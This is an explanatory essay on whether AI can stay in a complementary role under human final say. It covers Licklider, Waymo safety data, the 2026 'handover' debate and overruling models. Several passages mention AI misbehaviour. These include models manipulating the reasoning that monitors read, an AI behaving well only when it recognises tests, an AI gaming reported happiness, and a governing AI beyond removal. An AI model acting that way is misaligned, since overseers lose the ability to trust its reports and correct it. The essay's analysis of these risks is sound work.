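# Can AI be kept in a complementary role? The case for human-AI symbiosis and the evidence for and against it

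## What a complementary role for AI means

Human-AI symbiosis is the idea that advanced AI should work beside people and strengthen their judgement, while people decide what gets done. Few object to this as long as people have better judgement than AI. Engineers, economists and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether people could keep AI as a partner if its judgement became better than theirs, and whether the partnership would improve either side's work. Some of this disagreement arises because they use "complementary" to describe several different arrangements.

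### The terms

*Augmentation* is the use of AI to help a person perform better than they would alone, as when a translator produces a better text by drafting with a language model. *Automation* is the use of AI to carry out a whole task without a person, as when a program reads a company's invoices, matches them to orders and pays them.

*Complementarity* is a stricter standard than augmentation because it requires a person and an AI together to do better than either does alone. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of the 100 tumours in a set of scans, and a program working alone finds 90. If the radiologist finds 94 with the program's help, that is complementarity, leaving false alarms aside. If the radiologist finds only 86 with its help, the program has still augmented the radiologist, but the hospital would find four more tumours by letting the program read the scans by itself.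 Both results fit the claim that AI helps doctors, but the doctor improves on the program's result only in the first case.

Economists use "complement" in a different sense. An *economic complement* is an input that raises the value of another input, and a substitute is one that lowers it. A program that reads scans cheaply is an economic complement to surgeons if it finds more tumours for them to remove, even if no person helps read the scans. The same program may be a substitute for the radiologist. So AI can complement human work in the economy as a whole without complementing it in the particular task the AI performs.

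Augmentation and automation can each help or harm people. In *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans*, Fischer contrasts a substituting force in history, which replaces workers, with a complementing force, which empowers them, and he bases his own research on the second. But he also sees a benefit in automating dull or dangerous jobs, such as finding hidden bombs. He acknowledges that even the complementary approach he prefers may lead people to rely too heavily on their tools and lose the ability to spell, do sums or find their way.

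Two more terms describe a person's role when a machine makes a decision. With a *human in the loop*, the decision takes effect only after a person approves it, as when a bank's program recommends refusing a loan and an officer must sign the refusal. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like a supervisor who can shut off a trading program. The practical difference is that the loan application waits if the officer does nothing, while the trades go through unless the supervisor steps in.

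*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including fields such as law and engineering design. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it exceeds people only at chess.

### Doing the work and having the final say

None of these terms specifies who is in charge. People can keep the *final say*, meaning the authority to decide what happens and to stop or reverse it, even over work that a machine does better than any person.

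A self-driving car is the clearest case. Engineers already define driving as separate from deciding where to go. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy of automated driving, defines the driving task as all the real-time functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic. These include steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not scheduling trips or choosing destinations and waypoints. A car can therefore do all the driving without choosing where to go. Passengers in the American company Waymo's robotaxis can change the destination, have the car pull over, or cancel the trip, according to its *Fully autonomous FAQs*.

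A passenger in a Waymo robotaxi chooses the destination and leaves the driving to the car, which drives well. Waymo reports that over 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 instead of about 1,025. These are the company's own figures, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside body, studied about 50 million earlier miles in four cities. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, though the robotaxis did worse than people in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The two studies count different kinds of crash, so their percentages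 are not directly comparable, but both favour the robotaxis.

That choice has limits. Waymo's *In-car features* explains that a passenger can end the ride early, but the car then looks for a safe place to stop. The company decides which parts of which cities the car will serve. The phrase "people have the final say" doesn't specify which people have it or over which decisions.

Electronic line-calling in tennis divides work and authority differently. Cameras track the ball, software determines within milliseconds whether it landed in or out, and, as Fischer describes it, neither the players nor the referee can challenge the result. The system both does the work and makes the final decision on each call. People still have authority over whether to use it, since tournament organisers chose the system and could presumably remove it.

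The distinction matters in the 2026 dispute among AI executives over handing decisions to machines. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, distinguishes AI governing society from AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car. Others use the same example to argue for a wider transfer of control. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), they reason that people should drive far less once statistics show that autonomous vehicles are safer, and that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational wherever AI can demonstrably prevent harm better than any person.

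That argument seems right for the driving. It applies to the choice of destination only with an extra premise, because accident rates can't show that a passenger chose the wrong place to go. Many real decisions, such as those about medical treatment, involve both kinds of question. A machine could be measurably better at estimating how likely a treatment is to work. Deciding whether the extra months of life are worth the side effects is much closer to choosing a destination.

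### Licklider's symbiosis

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider brought the word symbiosis into computing in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took it from biology, where it means two dissimilar organisms living in close union. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which depends on the tree for food.

Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" does not count a tool that merely extends the human arm or eye as symbiosis, because the person supplies all the initiative. It also excludes the large computer-centred control systems of his day, in which the remaining operators mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. Licklider wrote that those people were there "more to help than to be helped". On this view, an operator can be indispensable to a system without being a partner in it.

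Licklider's case for partnership began with his own working day. He could find no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant how to plot. Once, he had to compare six experimental results on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the data, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had chosen which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

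This is weak evidence. Licklider studied only himself, called the sampling inadequate, and dropped the detailed version of the study when he found that his main activity was keeping records. But his argument depends on clerical tasks making up a large share of intellectual work and on machines doing those tasks better, not on the exact figure.

Licklider divided the labour between people and computers. People would set the goals and criteria, form hypotheses, ask the questions and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations and fill in wherever the computer had no applicable routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the routine work between decisions. It could also help with judgement, by making elementary evaluations of proposed actions using statistics or game theory and by doing as much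 diagnosis and pattern-matching as it profitably could, though in those last two areas it would "accept a clearly secondary status".

This split rested on a comparison of abilities in 1960. People were flexible but slow and error-prone, while computers were fast and accurate but could not depart from their programs. Licklider reasoned that each could therefore supply what the other lacked. He assigned judgment to people because they were better at it, and did not argue that they had a right to it. If machines become better judges, this reason for the split no longer holds.

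He then listed five obstacles:

1. *Speed.* A computer of the time was too fast and too costly to wait for one person to think, so many users would have to share it. He pictured "thinking centers", 10 or 15 years off, that would combine a library with shared computers and connect to users by wire.
2. *Memory hardware.* Storing any sizeable part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars.
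3. *Memory organisation.* Users would need to retrieve information by name or by pattern, much faster than by searching through items one after another.
4. *Language.* People give each other goals, while programmers had to give computers every step in order. Licklider thought the gap between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle of all.
5. *Input and output.* Most computers offered little better than an electric typewriter. He wanted a surface on which person and machine could both write and draw, and eventually speech.

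All five obstacles concern the connection between the person and the computer. None concerns whether the person could check a computer that had become faster and better informed. Overcoming the language obstacle would also make cooperation much easier but less necessary, because the computer could accept a goal and work out the steps itself. Licklider expected computers to learn to do this "in due course".

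Near the beginning of his paper, Licklider wrote that symbiosis is "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems", a passage that people who cite the paper often leave out. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusive to it. He pointed out that a program could already prove theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and that it made similar errors. He expected symbiosis to belong to a "fairly long interim" before machines took over. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

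Licklider's concession of the distant future to machines was partly tactical, since he said he made it to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, and it isn't a worked-out forecast. But he made a similar reservation in his division of labour, where he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He promised that the interim would be the most creative and exciting period in human intellectual history, but not that it would last. Licklider gives a good description of a partnership between people and machines, but no argument that it would be permanent.

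### Engelbart's programme

Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a similar research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), crediting Licklider with the most general clear case for the modern computer as a working partner. His aim was to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated the trained person, language, tools and methods as one system, and held that any amplified intelligence belongs to that system, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. In his best-known illustration, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the view and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In a later scene the computer takes "the executive seat" for a minute or so and questions a user to define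 a concept for him, but the user started the process and can take the result apart afterwards. Engelbart wanted to begin with computer programmers, partly because progress is easy to measure when a program either works or doesn't, and partly because better programming would speed up the research itself. He saw no need to wait for more intelligent machines. He measured success against what an unaided human could do, which tests for augmentation. A test for complementarity would also require a comparison with the machine working alone.

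### Where AI stands in December 2026

In some fields Licklider's interim is over. Machines call the lines at major tennis tournaments and drive more safely than people on familiar city roads. Recent breakthroughs in mathematics, including an Anthropic result on what Mills calls a "Holy Grail" problem, have helped convince industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent. Some employees at the leading companies consider certain unreleased models too powerful ever to release. Castro reports that Amodei lists driving, writing software and designing a cancer drug as tasks where more automation could bring economic gains and, in some cases, save lives. So far machines have overtaken people one field at a time, and insiders still only expect superintelligence, which would exceed people in nearly all intellectual work.

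## Arguments for and against leaving the final say with people

Licklider's reason for leaving judgement to people fails once machines judge better, so anyone who still wants people to have the final say needs a different reason. In the autumn of 2026, writers in and around the AI industry argued about whether a good one exists. Most discussed it in terms of *handover*, in which people deliberately transfer authority over society's direction to AI.

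The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes talking to an employee of a big AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence exists, and it frightened him less than everyone dying. Teslo found such views common in San Francisco. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of them, and that the share is higher among core staff inside the labs. She had moved to the city only three weeks earlier, so her estimate is a rough impression.

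Most supporters of handover don't want AI to replace humanity. The essayist Scott Alexander defends handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) and distinguishes it from *successionism*, the view that AI should succeed people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. As Parekh summarises the essay, supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think *aligned* AIs (ones whose aims match what people want from them) might serve those interests best if they were in control.

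### Competence and the cost of refusing

The main argument for letting machines decide is about results:

1. When one decision-maker reliably gets better results than another, choosing the worse one causes avoidable harm.
2. For some decisions, a machine reliably gets better results than people.
3. People gain nothing from making those decisions themselves that would justify the harm.
4. So people should leave those decisions to the machine.

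Suppose human drivers do all the driving in a country where 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and a driving system would halve that number over the same trips. Insisting on human drivers would then mean 20,000 more deaths a year, or about 55 a day. If people kept driving a tenth of the miles, and deaths were proportional to miles, 22,000 people would die each year instead of 20,000. If the country switched over at an even pace across ten years, about 100,000 more people would die than with an overnight switch.

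One worry is that a fleet running the same software could fail everywhere at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. But the system saves enough lives to outweigh a good deal of this risk. If a faulty update would kill 100,000 people and had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, reducing the average number of lives saved from 20,000 to 19,000. Human drivers would do equally well only if that chance reached 20 per cent a year.

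The argument looks sound for driving. People who enjoy driving, or who would rather trust themselves than a computer, would suffer a real loss, but it is small compared with 20,000 deaths. Many of the dead would be pedestrians or people in other cars who had no part in the choice. Passengers would still pick the destination.

It helps that nearly everyone wants fewer crashes. Deaths are easy to count, and researchers can compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers over similar miles and get an answer within a few years. If a vehicle performs worse than its maker promised, a regulator can order it off the road.

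Even on the roads, though, the argument doesn't cover every decision. The same system could save more lives by driving at half the speed or by refusing to go out on icy nights, but crash data can't show how many hours of other people's time are worth giving up to save one life. Countries answer that question differently when they set speed limits, without any of them being mistaken about driving.

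### Extending the argument to government

The blogger Koenfucius (2026) asks in *Rule by AI* whether, if engineers solve alignment, it wouldn't be odd to use AIs only to advise politicians, given how biased and self-interested politicians are. A slow response to an epidemic can kill as many people as a year of traffic accidents, and a government that reliably responded faster would save them.

A supporter of AI government has to establish several premises that can be taken for granted with self-driving cars. One is an agreed goal. Voters disagree about how much growth to give up for equality, or how much privacy to give up for safety, so a machine that maximises any single measure favours some voters' priorities over others'. Another is a fair comparison between AI and human performance. Waymo's cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles, whereas a country has one economy and one foreign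 policy, and the results of its decisions take decades to appear and depend heavily on luck. An AI could build up a record in smaller jobs, such as managing a city's budget, but that would be weak evidence about how it would handle a war.

A ruler also has to deal with people who have plans of their own. In Koenfucius's post, an interview with Anthropic's model Claude, Claude's job specification for a ruler starts with knowledge of every relevant fact, including what people want, and this knowledge is often scattered. Bufton (2026), in *The Liberal Spirit of System*, recalls Adam Smith's complaint that the "man of system" imagines he can arrange society as easily as "the hand arranges the different pieces upon a chess-board", when people, unlike chess pieces, move by themselves. A superintelligence might have much less of the conceit and ignorance Smith complained about, but better prediction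 wouldn't resolve the rest of his complaint, since people may understand the plan perfectly well and want something else. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are sceptical on different grounds. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they deny that even human-level AI promises a truly post-human bureaucracy.

A supporter of handover can fairly answer that human governments don't meet these standards either, since no party proves its competence in a controlled trial before taking office. If the question is only whether an AI would govern better than actual politicians, the evidence doesn't have to be as good as Waymo's.

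The comparison with politicians fails because people might be unable to remove a governing AI. Voters can usually remove a party that disappoints them, and a regulator can withdraw a bad driving system because the cars don't control the regulator. A governing AI might control the regulator, the police and the army. The competence argument therefore supports letting an AI govern only if people could take the power back, or if they had such good evidence about the AI that they would never need to.

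### Self-determination

Teslo's main objection to handing control to an AI is that people would no longer decide where their civilisation is going, even in an optimistic scenario where they survive in comfort. Her premise is that directing one's own life, both alone and together with others, has worth apart from the results. Handover would end the shared part of this, so people have a reason to refuse it even if the AI would make better decisions.

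The premise is plausible in ordinary life. A mother who secretly arranged her adult son's career might choose better than he would have, but he would still have good reason to object. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein considered a similar case in an October 2026 column, which *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) summarises. He imagined a button that would make everyone richer and bring new cures and cheap energy, but would also make people permanently lose control to something they would barely understand. Klein was reluctant to press it, arguing that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity, and that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity".

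Fondacaro replies that this is the view from the top of the intellectual hierarchy. Klein's most vivid example is his father, a mathematician who saw OpenAI's systems solve his field's central problems in an afternoon. Most people have never worked at the edge of human knowledge, and they already live in a world that others understand better than they do. This reply seems right about the loss of status but is less convincing about the loss of control, because a person who doesn't understand monetary policy can still vote against the government that sets it.

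A single voter in a country of 100 million voters has almost no control, but voters jointly hold the power to dismiss whoever governs them, and handing the final say to AI would remove that power. Alexander's supporters could say that an aligned AI would count the wish for self-government among people's interests and leave them as much choice as they wanted. Philosophers in the republican tradition usually answer that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could change his mind. That answer won't persuade people who care only about how their lives actually go, and no experiment would settle the disagreement.

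Self-determination is a reason against giving AI the final say, but not necessarily one that outweighs every other. Preventing 20,000 road deaths a year matters more than people's wish to drive themselves. The wish to choose a country's laws is a stronger reason, but it would be very extreme to accept any number of deaths to preserve that choice.

Teslo also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once machines do all the work. This worry is serious but separate from the question of who has the final say, because people could lose all paid work to machines and keep political control, or the reverse.

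### Legitimacy

Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into the plan. The implied argument is that a government needs the consent of those it rules, or at least a fair procedure through which they could have refused it. Nobody has offered most of humanity such a procedure for handover, so a handover that AI companies carried out on their own would be illegitimate, however well the AI governed afterwards.

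The limited evidence on consent suggests that the public doesn't want to hand over the final say to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research presented Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia to slightly more than 2,000 Americans, who didn't regard them as positive. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls handover extremely unpopular with the public but mainstream in effective altruism, a movement with considerable influence in AI companies. A poll records first reactions to a description, and people might feel differently after living with the technology for ten years. Still, those who want the change bear the burden of getting consent. Teslo also quotes Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects AI to make some people permanently unemployable. Lin said that those people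 should be angry at him and other developers. He also said, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

A referendum could meet this objection for the people who voted in it, but not for their grandchildren, who would live under a ruler they had no chance to refuse. Democracies deal with that problem by holding regular elections. An AI government could similarly be given a fixed term, after which people would vote on whether to keep it. If the AI left office when it lost, this would answer most of the argument from legitimacy.

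The argument from legitimacy also causes trouble for some people who want human control, because "people" have the final say even if only one person has it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenarios, asked its own team how likely it is that the head of an AI company uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. The handful of people who answered gave guesses from 2 to 20 per cent. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order or quit, but a ruler with enough obedient machines wouldn't need them. Nobody has consented to government by a chief executive either, so the argument from legitimacy supports leaving the final say with the public, which is a narrower and more demanding aim than keeping it in human hands.

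### Correction

Suppose an AI's makers have given it slightly wrong aims. Perhaps they trained it to raise reported happiness, and it turns out to be good at changing what people report. The argument from correction starts there:

1. Nobody can be certain that a powerful AI has the right aims.
2. Some errors in its aims will become visible only after it has acted.
3. People can fix those errors only if someone outside the AI keeps the power to stop or change it.
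4. So, unless keeping that power costs too much, someone should keep it.

A simple calculation shows how much is too much. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's aims are wrong, *B* the yearly cost of keeping human control over an AI whose aims are right (including the cost of people wrongly overruling it), and *L* the yearly harm that people could prevent by stopping an AI whose aims are wrong. Keeping control is worthwhile, on average, when

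*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Suppose human control over a well-meaning AI government causes 20,000 extra deaths a year, the same number as in the earlier example of human drivers, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI's aims are wrong. Human control then saves lives on average if it would prevent more than 380,000 deaths a year when the aims are wrong. If the chance of wrong aims is only one in a thousand, the threshold rises to about 20 million. An AI that governed the world with the wrong aims could cause more deaths than that, and the lab employee whom Teslo met was worried about the death of everyone.

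The need for correction is the strongest argument for human authority because it doesn't depend on how much someone values making their own decisions. Even someone who cares only about saving lives should accept it. It also requires less human control than the other arguments do, since people need the power to stop and change the machine but can leave daily decisions to it.

Its weak point is the assumption that the power would work. If people noticed the error and managed to intervene only one time in ten, the threshold in the 5 per cent case would rise from 380,000 to 3.8 million deaths a year. The power to correct is also dangerous, since whoever holds it could change a governing AI's aims for bad reasons. Spreading that power among several institutions would reduce the danger but make the power slower to use.

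### Skill

Fischer worried that people who rely on their tools may forget how to spell or find their way. The same worry is more serious when applied to government. Good judgement needs practice, so people who stop making decisions will gradually lose the skill and the understanding behind it. Without that understanding, they can't tell when to take back control or what to do with it. So a society that wants to be able to resume control has to keep some people making decisions.

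Experiments would have to show whether and how fast skills decay like this, and the answer probably differs between skills. Even if they do decay, the argument shows only that people need practice, which needn't involve real decisions. An airline can keep its pilots competent in a simulator while the autopilot flies the passengers. Drivers could train in simulators too. If nobody could drive any more, a society with reliable driving systems might not miss the ability much, except when the systems failed.

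A simulator for legislators is harder to imagine, because they learn partly by living with the results of their laws and facing voters who dislike them. A reserve parliament that debated imaginary bills would have neither experience. Klein's picture of people handing over their lives to incomprehensible systems, one sensible decision at a time, fits this case well. The competence argument could justify each step, and people could lose the ability to govern without anyone having decided to give it up.

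The argument from skill depends on the argument from correction. Forgetting how to use control matters, for this purpose, only if people might need to take it back.

### Questions that may have no expert

The competence argument assumes that one decision-maker can be better than another. This makes sense for questions of fact, because a forecast can turn out right or wrong. But people also have to decide whether to spend a limited health budget on premature babies or on the very old, and there may be no result that would show either choice to be correct. If so, nobody can show that a machine is better at such decisions, and the argument gives no reason to leave them to a machine.

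Sceptics can object to this in two ways. Many philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers, and a machine might be better at finding them. Even those who disagree can accept that some moral judgements are better informed and more consistent than others. An AI that had read every argument about the health budget, and found that a minister's position contradicted what she said last year, would be worth listening to. But people who believe in moral experts haven't agreed on how to recognise one, so a machine couldn't establish its expertise the way a car can.

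The other difficulty is that if nobody is an expert on values, then people aren't experts either. Their claim to decide has to come from somewhere else, most naturally from the fact that it is their money and their lives, which is the argument from self-determination again. The AI could also make up for its own lack of expertise by asking people what they value and adding up the answers. But a method that counts everyone equally can give a different result from one that gives extra weight to the worst off, and choosing between such methods is another question of value.

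In practice, questions of value and fact are mixed together, and a lot of political disagreement is about facts. Two politicians who both want cheaper housing may disagree only about whether rent control would produce it. A machine that settled the factual part would leave people with fewer decisions, though perhaps harder ones.

### Alexander's versions of handover

Alexander describes five versions of "handover", which Parekh lists as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names alone suggest very different amounts of power. Kemal Atatürk modernised Turkey from above, and its army later saw itself as the guardian of his programme. A president holds an office with known limits. A parliament suggests several AIs that have to agree. In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and leaves everything else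 to them.

The arguments for human authority apply more strongly to some of these arrangements than to others. An AI president who served under the same rules as a human one would face re-election, so objections about legitimacy and the difficulty of correcting mistakes would be much weaker. A night-watchman AI would leave people most of their self-determination, arguably more than many governments do now. But it could do its job only if nobody could overpower it, which would also make a mistake in its aims hard to correct. A parliament of AIs would guard against one bad member but would offer little protection if similar training had given all of them the same flaw.

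Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last version, in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The argument for this is that if the AI wants what is good for people and understands it better than they do, any instruction they add can only hold it back. Teslo considers the *AI 2040* proposal, written by several prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of how a handover would go.

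Teslo replies by asking how anyone could ever determine that an AI is benevolent. At present nobody can. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that one of OpenAI's main safety tools, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning. These admissions are more credible because they are awkward for OpenAI.

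A partly convincing defense of handover is that Alexander would hand over control only after people had satisfied themselves about the AI. They can't do so yet, which is a reason to wait and work on verification, but not to refuse forever. Nobody has verified the benevolence of human rulers either, and some of them have been monstrous. If waiting means worse government in the meantime, it leads to deaths, just as waiting to hand over driving does.

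A bad president grows old, depends on other people's cooperation, and usually has rivals of similar intelligence. A superintelligent ruler might have none of these limits, which weakens the comparison with human rulers. People would therefore need much better evidence before trusting such an AI. Good behaviour in tests wouldn't be enough, because an AI that wanted power for bad reasons would also behave well if it could recognise the tests.

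Waiting to hand over the final say also sacrifices less than the competence argument implies, because people could have most of the benefits of capable AI without handing it over. A self-driving car can save lives while people keep the power to recall it, and an AI can design a vaccine or draft a better budget while people keep the right to say no. Handover adds only the benefit of removing their veto, which is the quantity *B* in the calculation above. That benefit may be large if machines come to act much faster than people can follow.

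### Ball and the question of inevitability

All of this assumes that people have a choice. Dean Ball, who leads the strategic futures team at OpenAI, thinks much of the AI industry has stopped believing they do. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), published in November, adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard the month before and states his own views, not the company's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that researchers largely expect AI to exceed human abilities, to become better suited to running companies and governing bodies, and so to take them over. Few of them call this good. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," Ball said.

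Ball opposes the displacement of people by AI and does not think it is inevitable. He said it has been slower than believers in it predicted. If someone had described today's AI systems to one of them five or ten years ago, he said, that person would probably have expected far more joblessness and loss of human control by now. He wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities, and wants society to work out what its institutions should look like alongside AI. His team asks how to restructure free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*).

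Ball's evidence deserves some weight. People who assumed that capability would quickly lead to displacement seem to have misunderstood how companies and governments adopt technology. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* raises one explanation, that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. But Ball is guessing what these people would have predicted instead of checking predictions they recorded. Employment is also an indirect measure of authority, since a manager can keep her job while approving whatever the software recommends. And displacement could still speed up, particularly if the systems that could run a whole company have only just arrived or don't exist yet.

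Ball named something that would prove him wrong. He said that if companies run by AI alone started winning against those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go. This is a good test because it concerns authority as well as work. If a company run entirely by AI took customers from companies with human management, that would show that keeping people in charge is a competitive disadvantage. The arguments from self-determination and legitimacy would be as good as before, but acting on them would require a law or an agreement that bound every competitor.

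An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks the pressure to hand control to AI is already visible. He wrote that opposing handover is easy in principle, but that organisations of every kind have succeeded by giving more of themselves over to the machine world, whatever their original goals. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but does not object to delegating ordinary work, and points out that his own coding assistant makes decisions for him all day. Yet every alternative he has seen for a world with superintelligence looks to him either worse than handover or too unstable to last. The only plan he considers better is not to build superintelligence.

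Mowshowitz examines one attempt at a middle way, by computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak would use aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep the aligned ones ahead, so that no misaligned AI becomes powerful enough to endanger the world. People would stay in control throughout. Barak says that the current path instead leads to a quick loss of control. His plan would need a cap on the pace of AI progress, and by Mowshowitz's account, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

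## Formal models of when a person adds something to a stronger machine

A human veto over AI does little harm if people mostly use it to catch the machine's mistakes, but a lot if they mostly overrule the machine when it is right. Several groups of researchers have worked out mathematically when a person can improve on a machine that is right more often than the person is. In all of their models this is possible, but the conditions become harder to meet as the machine improves.

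### The override example

Suppose an AI is right in 90 per cent of two-way choices, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and a doctor is right in 70 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is just as accurate on the X-rays the AI gets wrong as on the others. Out of 100 X-rays, both are right on 63 and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 34, where the AI is right on 27 and the doctor on 7.

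If the doctor always defers to the AI, they get 90 right. If she always trusts herself, they get 70 right. To beat 90, she has to overrule the AI in some of the 7 cases without overruling it in too many of the 27. Let *g* be the share of the 7 cases in which she overrules it, and *b* the share of the 27. The number of right answers is then

90 + 7*g* − 27*b*,

which is more than 90 only if *g* is more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as large as *b*. A doctor who overrules the AI in 5 of the 7 cases and 8 of the 27 is more than twice as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. Yet she lowers the total to 87.

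Now suppose the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and the doctor is no better than before. In 1,000 X-rays, there are 7 in which she is right and the AI is wrong, and 297 in which the AI is right and she is wrong. She improves on the AI only if the rate at which she overrules it is more than about 42 times as high in the first group as in the second. Even if she overruled it in all 7 of the first group, overruling it in 7 of the 297 would cancel the benefit.

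The required ratio is the AI's odds of being right (99 to 1) divided by the doctor's (7 to 3), or about 42. When the AI is already good, cutting its errors to a tenth raises the ratio roughly tenfold. It also reduces the most the doctor could add, here from 7 percentage points to 0.7. Training her until she is right 90 per cent of the time would only lower the ratio to 11. She can still improve on the AI despite being less accurate overall, but she has to be very good at recognising which cases to overrule.

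### Shared errors and private information

People and machines often find the same cases hard, so their errors are rarely independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases where only the person is right *opportunity* and the share where only the AI is right *risk*. Someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would be more accurate than the better of the two by the smaller of these shares.

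Risk minus opportunity always equals the gap in accuracy, which is 20 points for the doctor and the 90 per cent AI. This fixes how shared errors change the required ratio:

| Share of the AI's errors on which the doctor is right | Opportunity | Risk | Required ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| 70% (independent errors) | 7% | 27% | 3.9 |
| Half | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| One in ten | 1% | 21% | 21 |

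If she makes every mistake that the AI makes, she can't help at all.

Shi and colleagues measured opportunity and risk on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, using the most common answer among three people as the human answer. The people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3 per cent. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and the people wrong on 15.5 per cent (the risk). If their errors had been independent, the opportunity would have been about 21.7 per cent, so much of the potential benefit was missing. When people had the AI's help, they corrected its errors even less often.

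A person may still be a more useful partner for an AI than a second AI. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with older image-recognition programs. In its model, a person paired with a machine beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines only within a "relatively narrow band" where the person and the machine are about equally accurate. Uncorrelated errors would make the band wider but still limited. This comparison is about whether to add a person or a second program, not whether a person improves on the one program already in use.

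Private information can help a person improve on the AI's answers much more than general skill can. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from the 1950s, a formula may reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Suppose that for 2 X-rays in every 100 the doctor knows something equally decisive, such as that a technician swapped two patients' images, and that the AI is wrong both times. If she overrules it only then, the number of right answers rises from 90 to 92, even though she reads X-rays much less accurately than the AI. This advantage lasts only while the AI lacks the information, and access to the hospital's records might end it.

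Relying on strong confidence in place of such knowledge is risky. Suppose the doctor is 95 per cent sure about each of 100 X-rays and is right about 95 of them. She and the AI agree on 94, and both are right about all of those. They disagree on the other 6, and she is right about only one. Her confidence is accurate on average, but if she relied on it to overrule the AI, she would be wrong in five of the six disagreements.

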